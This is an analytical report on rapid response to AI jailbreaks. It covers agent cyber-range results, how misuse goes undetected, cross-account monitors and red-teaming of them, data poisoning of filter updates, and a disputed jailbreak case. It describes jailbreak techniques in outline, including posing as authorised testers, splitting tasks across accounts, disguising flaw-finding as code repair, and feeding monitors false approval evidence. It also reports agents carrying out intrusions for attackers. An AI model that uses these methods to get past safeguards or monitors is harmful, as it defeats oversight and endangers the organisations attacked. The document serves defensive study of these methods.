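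A horizon that doubles every 4.2 months grows about sevenfold in a year. If developers still took ten days to correct a jailbreak, the longest task an agent could reliably finish within one unnoticed session would also grow sevenfold. The trend may not continue, and the strongest models are already hard to measure with existing tests. AISI's set has only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

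The newest results come from a harder simulation, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

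At the median speed, an attacker could complete 15 such runs in sequence in a ten-day window for about $2,500, and many more in parallel. A one-day window would still leave time for one run. In this setting, rapid response can limit the number of victims but may not protect the first one.

AISI turned off the models' safeguards, so its test represents an attacker who has bypassed all of them for the whole session. The simulated network's computers had automatic protection, but nobody monitored or responded to alarms. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, cautioned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. His comments appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major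 Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

A long session also gives defenders more chances to interrupt it. Suppose a live monitor had a 10% chance of stopping an attack at each of 32 steps, independently of the others. The agent would complete all 32 steps only about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). The monitor would do much worse if every step looked like authorised security testing, because it would then miss them all for the same reason. The monitor also has to act during the session, since a reviewer who reads the logs once a day would often find a 15-hour attack already over.

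Fixing the filter doesn't remove an attacker from a network. Someone who used a jailbroken agent to get in may keep that access and continue with ordinary tools. But the network's owner can respond by isolating machines, changing passwords and restoring data from backups. Except for any theft of data, a break-in may therefore be reversible, while the disclosure of instructions for a weapon is not.

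Recent attacks show that AI can increase harm without any single session being catastrophic. In November 2026, attackers disrupted some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the government had not identified the tools, and regular benefit and pension payments continued. The article does not show that anyone jailbroke a commercial model. AI-assisted attacks had been rising more widely since September, and the NCSC said those attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and could do nothing that ordinary attackers could not. Their attacks had, however, become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

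### Which harms leave time for a correction

Scams, harassment and routine break-ins through known weaknesses mostly fit the additive model. Each success does limited harm, so the total depends on the number of successes, and a developer who halves the window prevents a good part of that harm. The recent attacks that the NCSC describes also fit this model. But an ordinary method can do exceptional damage if the target is a hospital or a power station.

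A beginner's attempt to make a known biological weapon is closer to the case in which harm requires many answers, though practical skill seems to limit beginners at least as much as information does. This conclusion is doubtful for current models because the trial used models from mid-2025. Repeating the trial would help, but it would have to be much larger. A reasonable chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 300 people in each group, by a standard calculation. A third group could have access to the models on only one day in five, to simulate a developer repeatedly closing jailbreaks and attackers finding new ones. If that group got as far as the group with constant access, closing jailbreaks quickly would offer little protection against beginners. If it got no further than the group without models, the case for rapid response would be much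 stronger than it is now.

The evidence on expert groups is mixed, since Mythos 5 compressed months of planning into 16 hours but every attack plan had critical gaps. Researchers could learn more by giving some teams the model for one hour, others for 16 hours and others for several weeks. The teams would work on a harmless task like the one about rice, and independent experts would grade the results. If one hour brought most of the benefit, the developer would have to block the first successful jailbreak. Harmless tasks are only a substitute for dangerous ones, but they allow researchers to publish the results.

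An agent taking over a critical network is the clearest candidate for a catastrophe from one session, if the network's defenders do not stop it. AISI has so far tested models against networks without active defenders. It plans simulations with live monitoring and incident response, and the next version of Zero Energy will have starting points both inside and outside the network. Testing a jailbroken agent with the developer's own filters and monitors switched on, and recording how many steps it completes before they stop it, would also help. If the agent usually got no further than surveying the network, the developer would have time to respond.

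## Will attackers be noticed, and can they corrupt the updates?

A developer can correct only the jailbreaks it notices. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark by treating a language model's verdicts as the truth. A real developer relies on what its monitors, reviewers and outside researchers find, and they miss the attackers who hide best.

Anthropic studied a sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers and probes. The updates should help against attackers who resemble the people behind those accounts, but may do little against attackers whose methods kept them out of the sample.

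A developer can estimate how many cases it misses if it has two independent ways of finding them. Suppose live monitoring finds 60 cases in a month, investigators working separately find 50, and 30 cases are on both lists. The investigators found half of the cases that the monitoring found. If they also found half of all cases, there were about 100 in total, and the developer missed about 20. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. The estimate is too low if some attackers are hard to find by either method, which is likely when attackers are trying to hide.

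### Why a successful jailbreak may go unnoticed

The judge that reviews conversations may make mistakes. It needs a definition of harm, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that nobody can specify every harmful intention in advance. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a researcher who used Claude to redesign toxins for a national research programme and asked it to keep the progress reports vague. Anthropic's biology classifier hardly interfered, because the company had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm, and the same work could lead to medicines. A judge that reads only the conversation often cannot tell whether such work is meant to cause harm or to develop medicines.

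Sometimes no single conversation contains enough to flag. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid its aims and divided the work among many sessions. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that would keep working without Claude.

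The developer may also have no record to search, because some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer does not keep their conversations. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude, and found that the platform used such a service to hide what the scientists were asking. A live filter doesn't need a stored copy, but when it misses something, the developer can't go back to find the mistake or run an improved filter over old conversations.

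The finder may also keep the method private. A criminal group or a government's hackers would lose a useful tool by revealing it. If hobbyists and paid testers have not found the same technique, their reports will not help the developer block it.

Such a group can hide its traffic as well as its method. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen access keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The hacker's requests were mixed with the real owners' requests, so a reviewer of one of those accounts would have seen a customer with a normal history.

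### A hundred harmful conversations among ten million

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 99 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the monitor is more accurate than most of those described so far. Piet and colleagues' monitor for new jailbreaks, with its 1% false positive rate, would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day.

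If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, 10,100 flags take about 1,680 hours, a day's work for 210 people. A slower and better model could check the flags first. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and dismissed 98% of the false ones, it would leave about 94 harmful conversations and 200 harmless ones, which six people could review in a day. The developer would then miss six harmful conversations instead of one, and more if the second model tended to be wrong about the same conversations as the first.

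Skipping the review would damage the next update. If a developer trained a filter on all 10,100 flagged conversations as examples of jailbreaks, 99% of those examples would be harmless conversations.

### What failed attempts reveal

Failed attempts are far more common than successes, and a developer who acts on them may stop an attacker before any attempt works. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the account is banned. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of a ban on any attempt is then 49.95%, so the attacker succeeds before losing the account with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 49.95), or about 0.2%. An attacker with 100 such accounts has about an 18% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

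Without bans, one account could make 1,000 attempts and have a 63% chance of succeeding. Bans limit each account to about two attempts on average, so an attacker needs about 500 accounts for the same chance. The filter itself is no harder to beat, so the protection depends on how difficult it is to open new accounts.

This may be little trouble for a well-funded group. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into other models, and quickly moved to a second pool after Anthropic banned the first. In the calculation above, 5,000 accounts would make success almost certain. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time, and can require users to prove their identity.

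Another laboratory began its campaign by sending Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to make the model reveal its private reasoning. Anthropic reports that most failed, and that the laboratory then ran a larger operation using the few techniques that had worked. This laboratory wanted training data rather than forbidden answers, but someone looking for a jailbreak could work the same way. A developer watching for repeated failures would have thousands of chances to notice the testing before the main operation began.

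Investigating a blocked request can reveal much more than who sent it. Anthropic found the life scientists' platform after its biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The filter had stopped every exchange connected with the request, so an AI developer interested only in successful jailbreaks might have closed the case. Anthropic investigated further and banned all the accounts associated with the platform, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer also changed the service to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

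If the developer acted on every blocked request, it would ban many honest users. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of ten million harmless requests a day, and half of those refusals lead to a ban. The developer would then ban up to 2,500 innocent people daily. Waiting for several blocked requests before acting would spare most of them, but it would also give every attacker more attempts per account.

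### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case of late detection in unusual detail. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It attributed the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and informed victims and the authorities.

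The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broken into a handful of them. It had stolen data and created ways to get back in, and the evidence suggests it handed this access to other teams, which banning its accounts could not undo.

The safeguards relied on Claude being able to tell an authorised security test from an attack, and on the individual tasks in a harmful operation looking harmful. The operators claimed to be testing defences and gave Claude small tasks that each seemed legitimate, which Anthropic described as jailbreaking it. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work. The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it, reaching thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. A group working at a human pace could have been much harder to notice, but it would have lost most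 of the speed that made Claude useful.

The ten-day investigation was short by ordinary standards, but it was long compared with the attack. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to go from scanning a target to getting inside, and two to six hours to search a database and extract valuable data. The exposure also began before those ten days. Anthropic does not say when the campaign started or how many of the break-ins happened before it noticed, so the full period of exposure could have been much longer.

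Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began developing earlier warning systems. By September 2026, it reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's methods. It had found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which it credited to their stronger safeguards. This is encouraging, but like the count of 832 banned accounts, it reflects only the activity Anthropic noticed.

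### Monitoring many accounts together

A monitor that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect misuse that is visible only across several. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of someone trying to get a remote job under a false identity. Honest applicants also ask for help with a CV or an interview, so a developer has to compare many users' requests to detect the fraud. The paper calls for monitors that track related activity across conversations.

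Several of the same researchers then helped to build one. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) first created an attack that divides a cybersecurity task among AI agents on different accounts. An ordinary monitor caught it only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks. Even with the work divided, a weak model that could not complete any of the tasks alone completed 37% to 40% of them by directing stronger agents that did not know the purpose of their work.

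The new monitor scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from all accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. The researchers hid attacks among harmless conversations and compared the two kinds of monitor.

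| Harmless conversations for each attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. This matters because, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, an agent working through a divided task typically does smaller harms, such as obtaining passwords, several steps before the main one.

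These results fall far short of what a large service would need. Refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations, roughly 30 times the rate that Anthropic reports for its weapons filters, would mean about 147,000 refusals a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations. The test was also easier than real use would be. Even in its harder version, about one conversation in a hundred belonged to an attack, compared with one in 100,000 in the example of 10 million conversations. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of looking across accounts shrinks as harmless traffic grows. For now, such a monitor seems better suited to choosing what investigators should read than to refusing requests by itself.

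The researchers tested the monitor against attackers who adapted. Six people with full knowledge of it attacked successive versions for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. They found that they could disguise related requests so that the monitor grouped them separately. They also found that ambiguous material stayed in the monitor's memory and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems, but they say the monitor still "does not solve" distributed misuse.

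The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same technique when they switched accounts. This finding was accidental, but it is the paper's most useful one for rapid response. In the ban calculation, each new account begins with a clean record. If a monitor can connect the accounts, failures on the first fifty count against the fifty-first, so having many accounts helps an attacker less. The monitor became more likely to flag a request as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer.

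Some of the six tried to mislead the monitor instead of avoiding it, by giving the reviewing model false evidence that their requests had been approved. The monitor caught them in 82% of 644 sessions.

### Learning from examples that attackers supply

Peng and colleagues warn that attackers might exploit the details of a rapid response system. That warning applies to the system's training data, because the next filter learns partly from what attackers send. An attacker who wants to corrupt an update has no reason to avoid detection, since an example can influence the next filter only if the developer finds it and trains on it. Better detection therefore doesn't solve this problem, and may even get the attacker's examples into the training data faster.

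A filter learns whatever best separates the examples labelled harmful from those labelled harmless. This works well if nobody has chosen the examples to mislead it, though the filter can still learn the wrong pattern. Sangfor's original filter, for example, had come to treat role-play itself as a sign of harm. An attacker who influences the training data may be able to cause such a mistake on purpose by using misleading examples, which researchers call data poisoning.

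An attacker who corrupts the updates might want the filter to block harmless requests. This could deny the service to one group of users, such as a competitor's customers or scientists in one field. It could also draw complaints that lead the developer to loosen the whole filter, which would let more attacks through. Or the attacker may want the filter to miss certain harmful requests while working normally on everything else.

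*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test on a publicly available filter. Manipulating 1% of the training data made the updated filter flag up to 100% of targeted harmless requests or miss up to 96% of harmful ones.

Damage of this kind can be almost invisible in the usual statistics. Suppose a filter blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, and a corrupted update makes it also block every question on a subject that accounts for one request in 10,000. The overall rate rises to only about 0.06%, which looks like normal variation.

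Rapid response is more exposed to corruption than ordinary training because proliferation turns each detected jailbreak into many training examples. Sangfor's system makes about 4,000 examples from a group that may contain only 30 conversations. If one person wrote three of those conversations and the system drew on all 30 equally, that person would influence a tenth of the new data. Sangfor's staff might notice something odd when they confirm the threat, but a filter that trains on its own labels, like the one in Piet and colleagues' experiment, has no human check.

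### Protecting the updates, and the time it takes

A developer can start by recording where each example came from. A tester whose identity it has checked deserves more trust than a new account. Checking takes time, and Sangfor's two hours of human work per update gives a rough idea of the delay. But the most valuable examples often come from real attackers, whom nobody can vouch for. To use these examples more safely, a person can describe how the jailbreak works and generate training data from the description, which keeps the attacker's own text out of the training set. This takes a skilled person perhaps several hours, and the description may leave out whatever made the jailbreak work.

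Limiting how much of the training data any one source can supply makes manipulation take more work. If the limit is 0.1%, an attacker needs ten sources to supply 1% of the data. Someone with thousands of accounts could do that easily, so the limit has to apply to groups of connected accounts, and the developer needs a reliable way to identify those groups.

The limit also removes part of the appeal of rapid response, which is that it can learn from one example. A monitor that detects 2% of successful uses makes its first detection at the 50th use on average, but a developer that requires three detections before retraining would wait until about the 150th. If the three detections have to come from unconnected people, the wait is longer, and the developer would never retrain on a jailbreak that one person keeps private.

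A text-matching rule could cover the gap. Such rules work much better against known attacks than against variants, but a person can read one in a minute and see what it will block, which nobody can do with a retrained filter. The developer could publish a rule the same day and take more time to retrain the filter.

Fixed regression tests are collections of harmful and harmless requests that every new filter must handle correctly before release. Running them takes Anthropic one or two hours. They catch errors only on the subjects they cover. If a filter blocks none of 300 harmless questions on a subject, the developer can be about 95% confident that it blocks fewer than 1% of similar ones (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Covering 1,000 subjects this well would take 300,000 questions, which are slow to write but only have to be written once.

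The tests should not draw on the same live traffic as the training data, or an attacker might corrupt both. The developer should also compare each filter with a fixed standard, not just with its predecessor. If each update is allowed to lose five points relative to the last, ten updates can lose fifty without failing a test.

In a staged release, the new filter first handles a small share of traffic. At 1% of 10 million conversations a day, it processes 100,000 on the first day, enough to show whether it blocks far too much. A subject that comes up once in 100,000 conversations would appear about once. The old filter still handles the other 99%, so the jailbreak keeps working for most users for an extra day. The developer could instead run the new filter silently beside the old one on all traffic and compare their decisions. That would cover about 400,000 conversations in an hour but use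 more computing power. Honest users complain about wrongful refusals, so both methods find those more easily than missed attacks, which attackers don't report.

Rollback means returning to an earlier filter when the new one is faulty. It adds no delay before release and may take only minutes, but it reopens the jailbreak that the update closed. If the misleading examples entered three updates ago, going back far enough also undoes two later corrections. A developer that recorded which examples went into each version can instead remove the bad ones, retrain and test again. Neither fix can start until someone notices the fault, and there may be no sign of it if the filter misses only one kind of attack.

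At the speeds Anthropic reports, an update takes forty minutes to train and two hours to test, so it could be ready in under three hours. Two hours of checking sources and a day of staged release bring the total to nearly 29 hours. The extra day allows some more fraud with scam letters, but it is long enough for a complete attack by an AI agent that can take over a simulated network in 15.4 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its median run.

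A developer could close that gap by blocking all requests on the subject, or sending them to a weaker model, while it checks the update. Legitimate users would lose a day of access, but the developer would not have to choose between leaving the jailbreak open and deploying an untested filter. It would need to do this sparingly, because attackers who learned of the policy could keep a subject restricted by repeatedly setting off alarms.

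## Does the correction arrive in time and hold? The Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off a new model for all users three days after releasing it, because of a report about one jailbreak. The model returned on 1 July with a new filter. The dates are unusually well documented, so the case is useful for judging how fast a developer can correct a jailbreak and how much the correction achieves. The parties still disagree about whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

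Soon after Claude Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim to have broken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It added that talking the model out of a refusal does not disable the filters, which run separately. On that account, Pliny got past one layer of the defence with requests that there was little reason for the other layers to block. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, nevertheless treats the restriction on cyberattacks as broken.

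A separate finding, by researchers at Amazon, led to the shutdown. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* relies on unnamed officials for the government's side and unnamed sources for the company's. Anthropic has also published its own dates. Times are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
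|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about the jailbreak. At least five other companies also call, that evening or the next morning. |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a company source. |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order covering both models. |
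| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5. |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces the new filter. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide. |

The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

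### What the Amazon researchers did

Anthropic gave the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, who founded the company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first programme to reward people for reporting security flaws. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). Her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* is the most detailed public one.

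The researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. The safeguards were apparently designed on the assumption that anyone looking for flaws would ask about security, but a model asked to repair code also has to find the flaws first. The planted flaws make the result more informative because the model had to find them by reading the code, whereas it might have remembered the well-known ones from its training.

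Moussouris says this is what defenders do every day. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses in someone else's code. Both are right about the same output, because a script that tests a repair may have to attempt the attack the repair should prevent. Anthropic later confirmed that, in one case, Fable 5 wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

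### The dispute over severity

Anthropic mainly argues that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. In its own tests, three other models, including its older Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as minor and says other public models could find them without any bypass.

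The government gave fewer details. In the fuller text of its statement, published in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic says that the order did not explain the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Sources told Axios that the researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An official said that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they fell short of Mythos's level. The government therefore seems to have worried about how capable the underlying model was, as well as what the researchers had got it to do.

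Amazon has not publicly explained its reasons. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not disclose those discussions. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Kahn could not establish why Amazon had tested the safeguards.

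About 100 security professionals, from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws, and that removing it hurt defenders. The letter is strong evidence that defenders valued the model but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

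Politics may also have influenced the order, so it is hard to read as a purely technical judgment of the jailbreak. Axios describes a long-running conflict between the administration and Anthropic, and an unnamed source told the outlet that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is persuasive about the flaws in the paper, which those models could also find, but it doesn't show whether the same request would have got Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. A direct test would use code whose flaws all the weaker models had missed. If Fable 5, with its original safeguards, repaired most of those flaws on request, the officials' concern would be justified. If it repaired none, or its filters blocked the harder cases, Anthropic would be right that the jailbreak exposed no special ability. Kahn, relying on Moussouris's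 description, writes that the technique did not unlock Mythos's most powerful abilities, such as linking several flaws into a complete attack.

### The safety margin and the new filter

Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a "safety margin". Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and Anthropic wants to stop those above 70. With a cutoff of 70, a disguise that lowers the score by 30 points would take a request from 90 to 60 and get it through. If the filter blocks everything above 40, the same disguise fails. It still works on a request that starts at 65, but Anthropic wasn't trying to stop that request. The lower cutoff also blocks honest requests that score between 40 and 70.

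Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its July post on the safeguards, it divided cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
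| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The Amazon jailbreak fits several of these rows, which helps to explain the dispute. Repairing known flaws is benign, finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk, and writing an exploit is high-risk. Anthropic describes the episode as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. But under its own July categories, the filters seem to have been required to stop the demonstration of an exploit, even though weaker models could also write that exploit.

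The new filter targets the behaviour described in the Amazon paper, and Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, as with Fable 5's other filters. Anthropic admits that the filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but its announcement gives no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about refusals before the shutdown.

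Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, because the requests were defensive, and that any attempt would make the model worse at repairing code. The 99% figure suggests she was wrong that a filter could not block the technique, but the extra refusals support her second point. After the model came back, she published a follow-up titled *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

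A developer can later shrink a margin that proves too large. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. The update did not cover the coding requests that the June filter affected.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 also limits what the new filter achieves, because Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. An attacker looking for those flaws could lose very little when the filter intervenes. The filter matters more if a request for repairs could also have produced findings that Opus 4.8 can't, but Anthropic says the Amazon paper contained none.

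### How long the correction took

The public could use the technique on Fable 5 for less than four days, from the release to the night of 12 June. Withdrawing the model ended the exposure about a day after Amazon's first calls to officials. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 online until it announced the new filter, the exposure might have lasted three weeks.

The controls lasted 18 days, but the engineering probably took less time, because Anthropic also had to review the evidence with officials and wait for their approval. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's announcement does not give the date the filter was ready, so the episode is consistent with the company's earlier estimate that it can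 often adjust a filter within 1 to 10 days, but does not confirm it.

It is also unclear when Anthropic could have started on a fix, because Kahn could not determine when Amazon first contacted the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic maintained that there was no serious fault to fix. In a case like this, much of the delay can come from arguing about how serious the fault is before anyone starts work on a filter.

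Researchers found this jailbreak and reported it, so Anthropic did not have to detect it in its traffic. A malicious user who discovered the same technique would have looked like a programmer asking for help with bugs. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so until about 9 July it could have run the new filter on conversations from the whole period of exposure. The filter would have flagged many honest repairs along with any attacks, and investigators would have needed other evidence, such as who owned the code, to tell them apart. Anthropic's announcement does not mention such a search.

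### Whether the correction holds

The 99% figure applies to one technique as the Amazon researchers described it. Even for that technique, a filter that blocked exactly 99% of requests would let through about ten of every 1,000 files submitted. Anthropic says the information in these cases may lack the detail an attacker needs. The figure does not cover other ways of disguising a search for flaws as ordinary programming, and an attacker who learned that repair requests no longer worked would presumably try those next.

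The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The department had imposed the controls, so CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But the public learned of this verdict from Anthropic, which didn't give the number of attempts or the methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers adapted their attacks to the new filter.

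About two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested it and found no universal jailbreak. The researchers built their attacks from 67 basic techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 with the same tools would cost more than $14,000, compared with $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5.

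This result is encouraging about Fable 5's safeguards as a whole, but it reveals little about the June correction. The researchers deliberately excluded attacks that use the target's responses to search for a working jailbreak. They also counted only universal jailbreaks, so a narrow one like Amazon's would not have appeared in the results. However, they adapted public techniques instead of copying them, because they expected developers to block exact copies while the underlying method still worked. A filter trained on one report might likewise block the reported attack but not variations of it.

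GPT-5.6 Sol, which did equally well in the July test, shows why such a result is not enough. About three weeks later, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, wrote in AI Frontiers that somebody had found a universal jailbreak of that model that got it to help with cyberattacks.

Gray Swan, another testing company, began publishing independent results in December, but the tests iAfrica describes are of later models such as Fable 5.2. No outside group appears to have published an adaptive test of the June filter. Researchers could run one by giving attackers the Amazon technique as a starting point, telling them how the filter works, and measuring how long they take to find a variant that gets the same help from the model.

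### Ratings for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Its July draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic wrote the draft with feedback from partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

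The rating starts with four scores. Capability gain measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth measures how many different tasks it works on. The other two measure how little effort an attack takes once someone knows the technique, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The sum gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if a fix would take a long time. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

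Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw discovered in widely used software and made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. Today the same output would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a similar framework, intended for use across companies. The framework scores four dimensions from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

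| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target only | Work in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs large spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

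The first two dimensions measure severity, the last two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still deserve attention under a company's ordinary policies.

The Amazon jailbreak's rating depends heavily on capability gain. Anthropic and the government could agree that the technique was easy to discover and took several manual steps to use, yet still reach opposite ratings. On Anthropic's account, the capability gain is zero, so the rating is as low as it can be. If the technique really exposed Mythos-level abilities, the gain might be 3 and the rating high. Using the framework would not have resolved this disagreement by itself, but both sides would have known which test to run.

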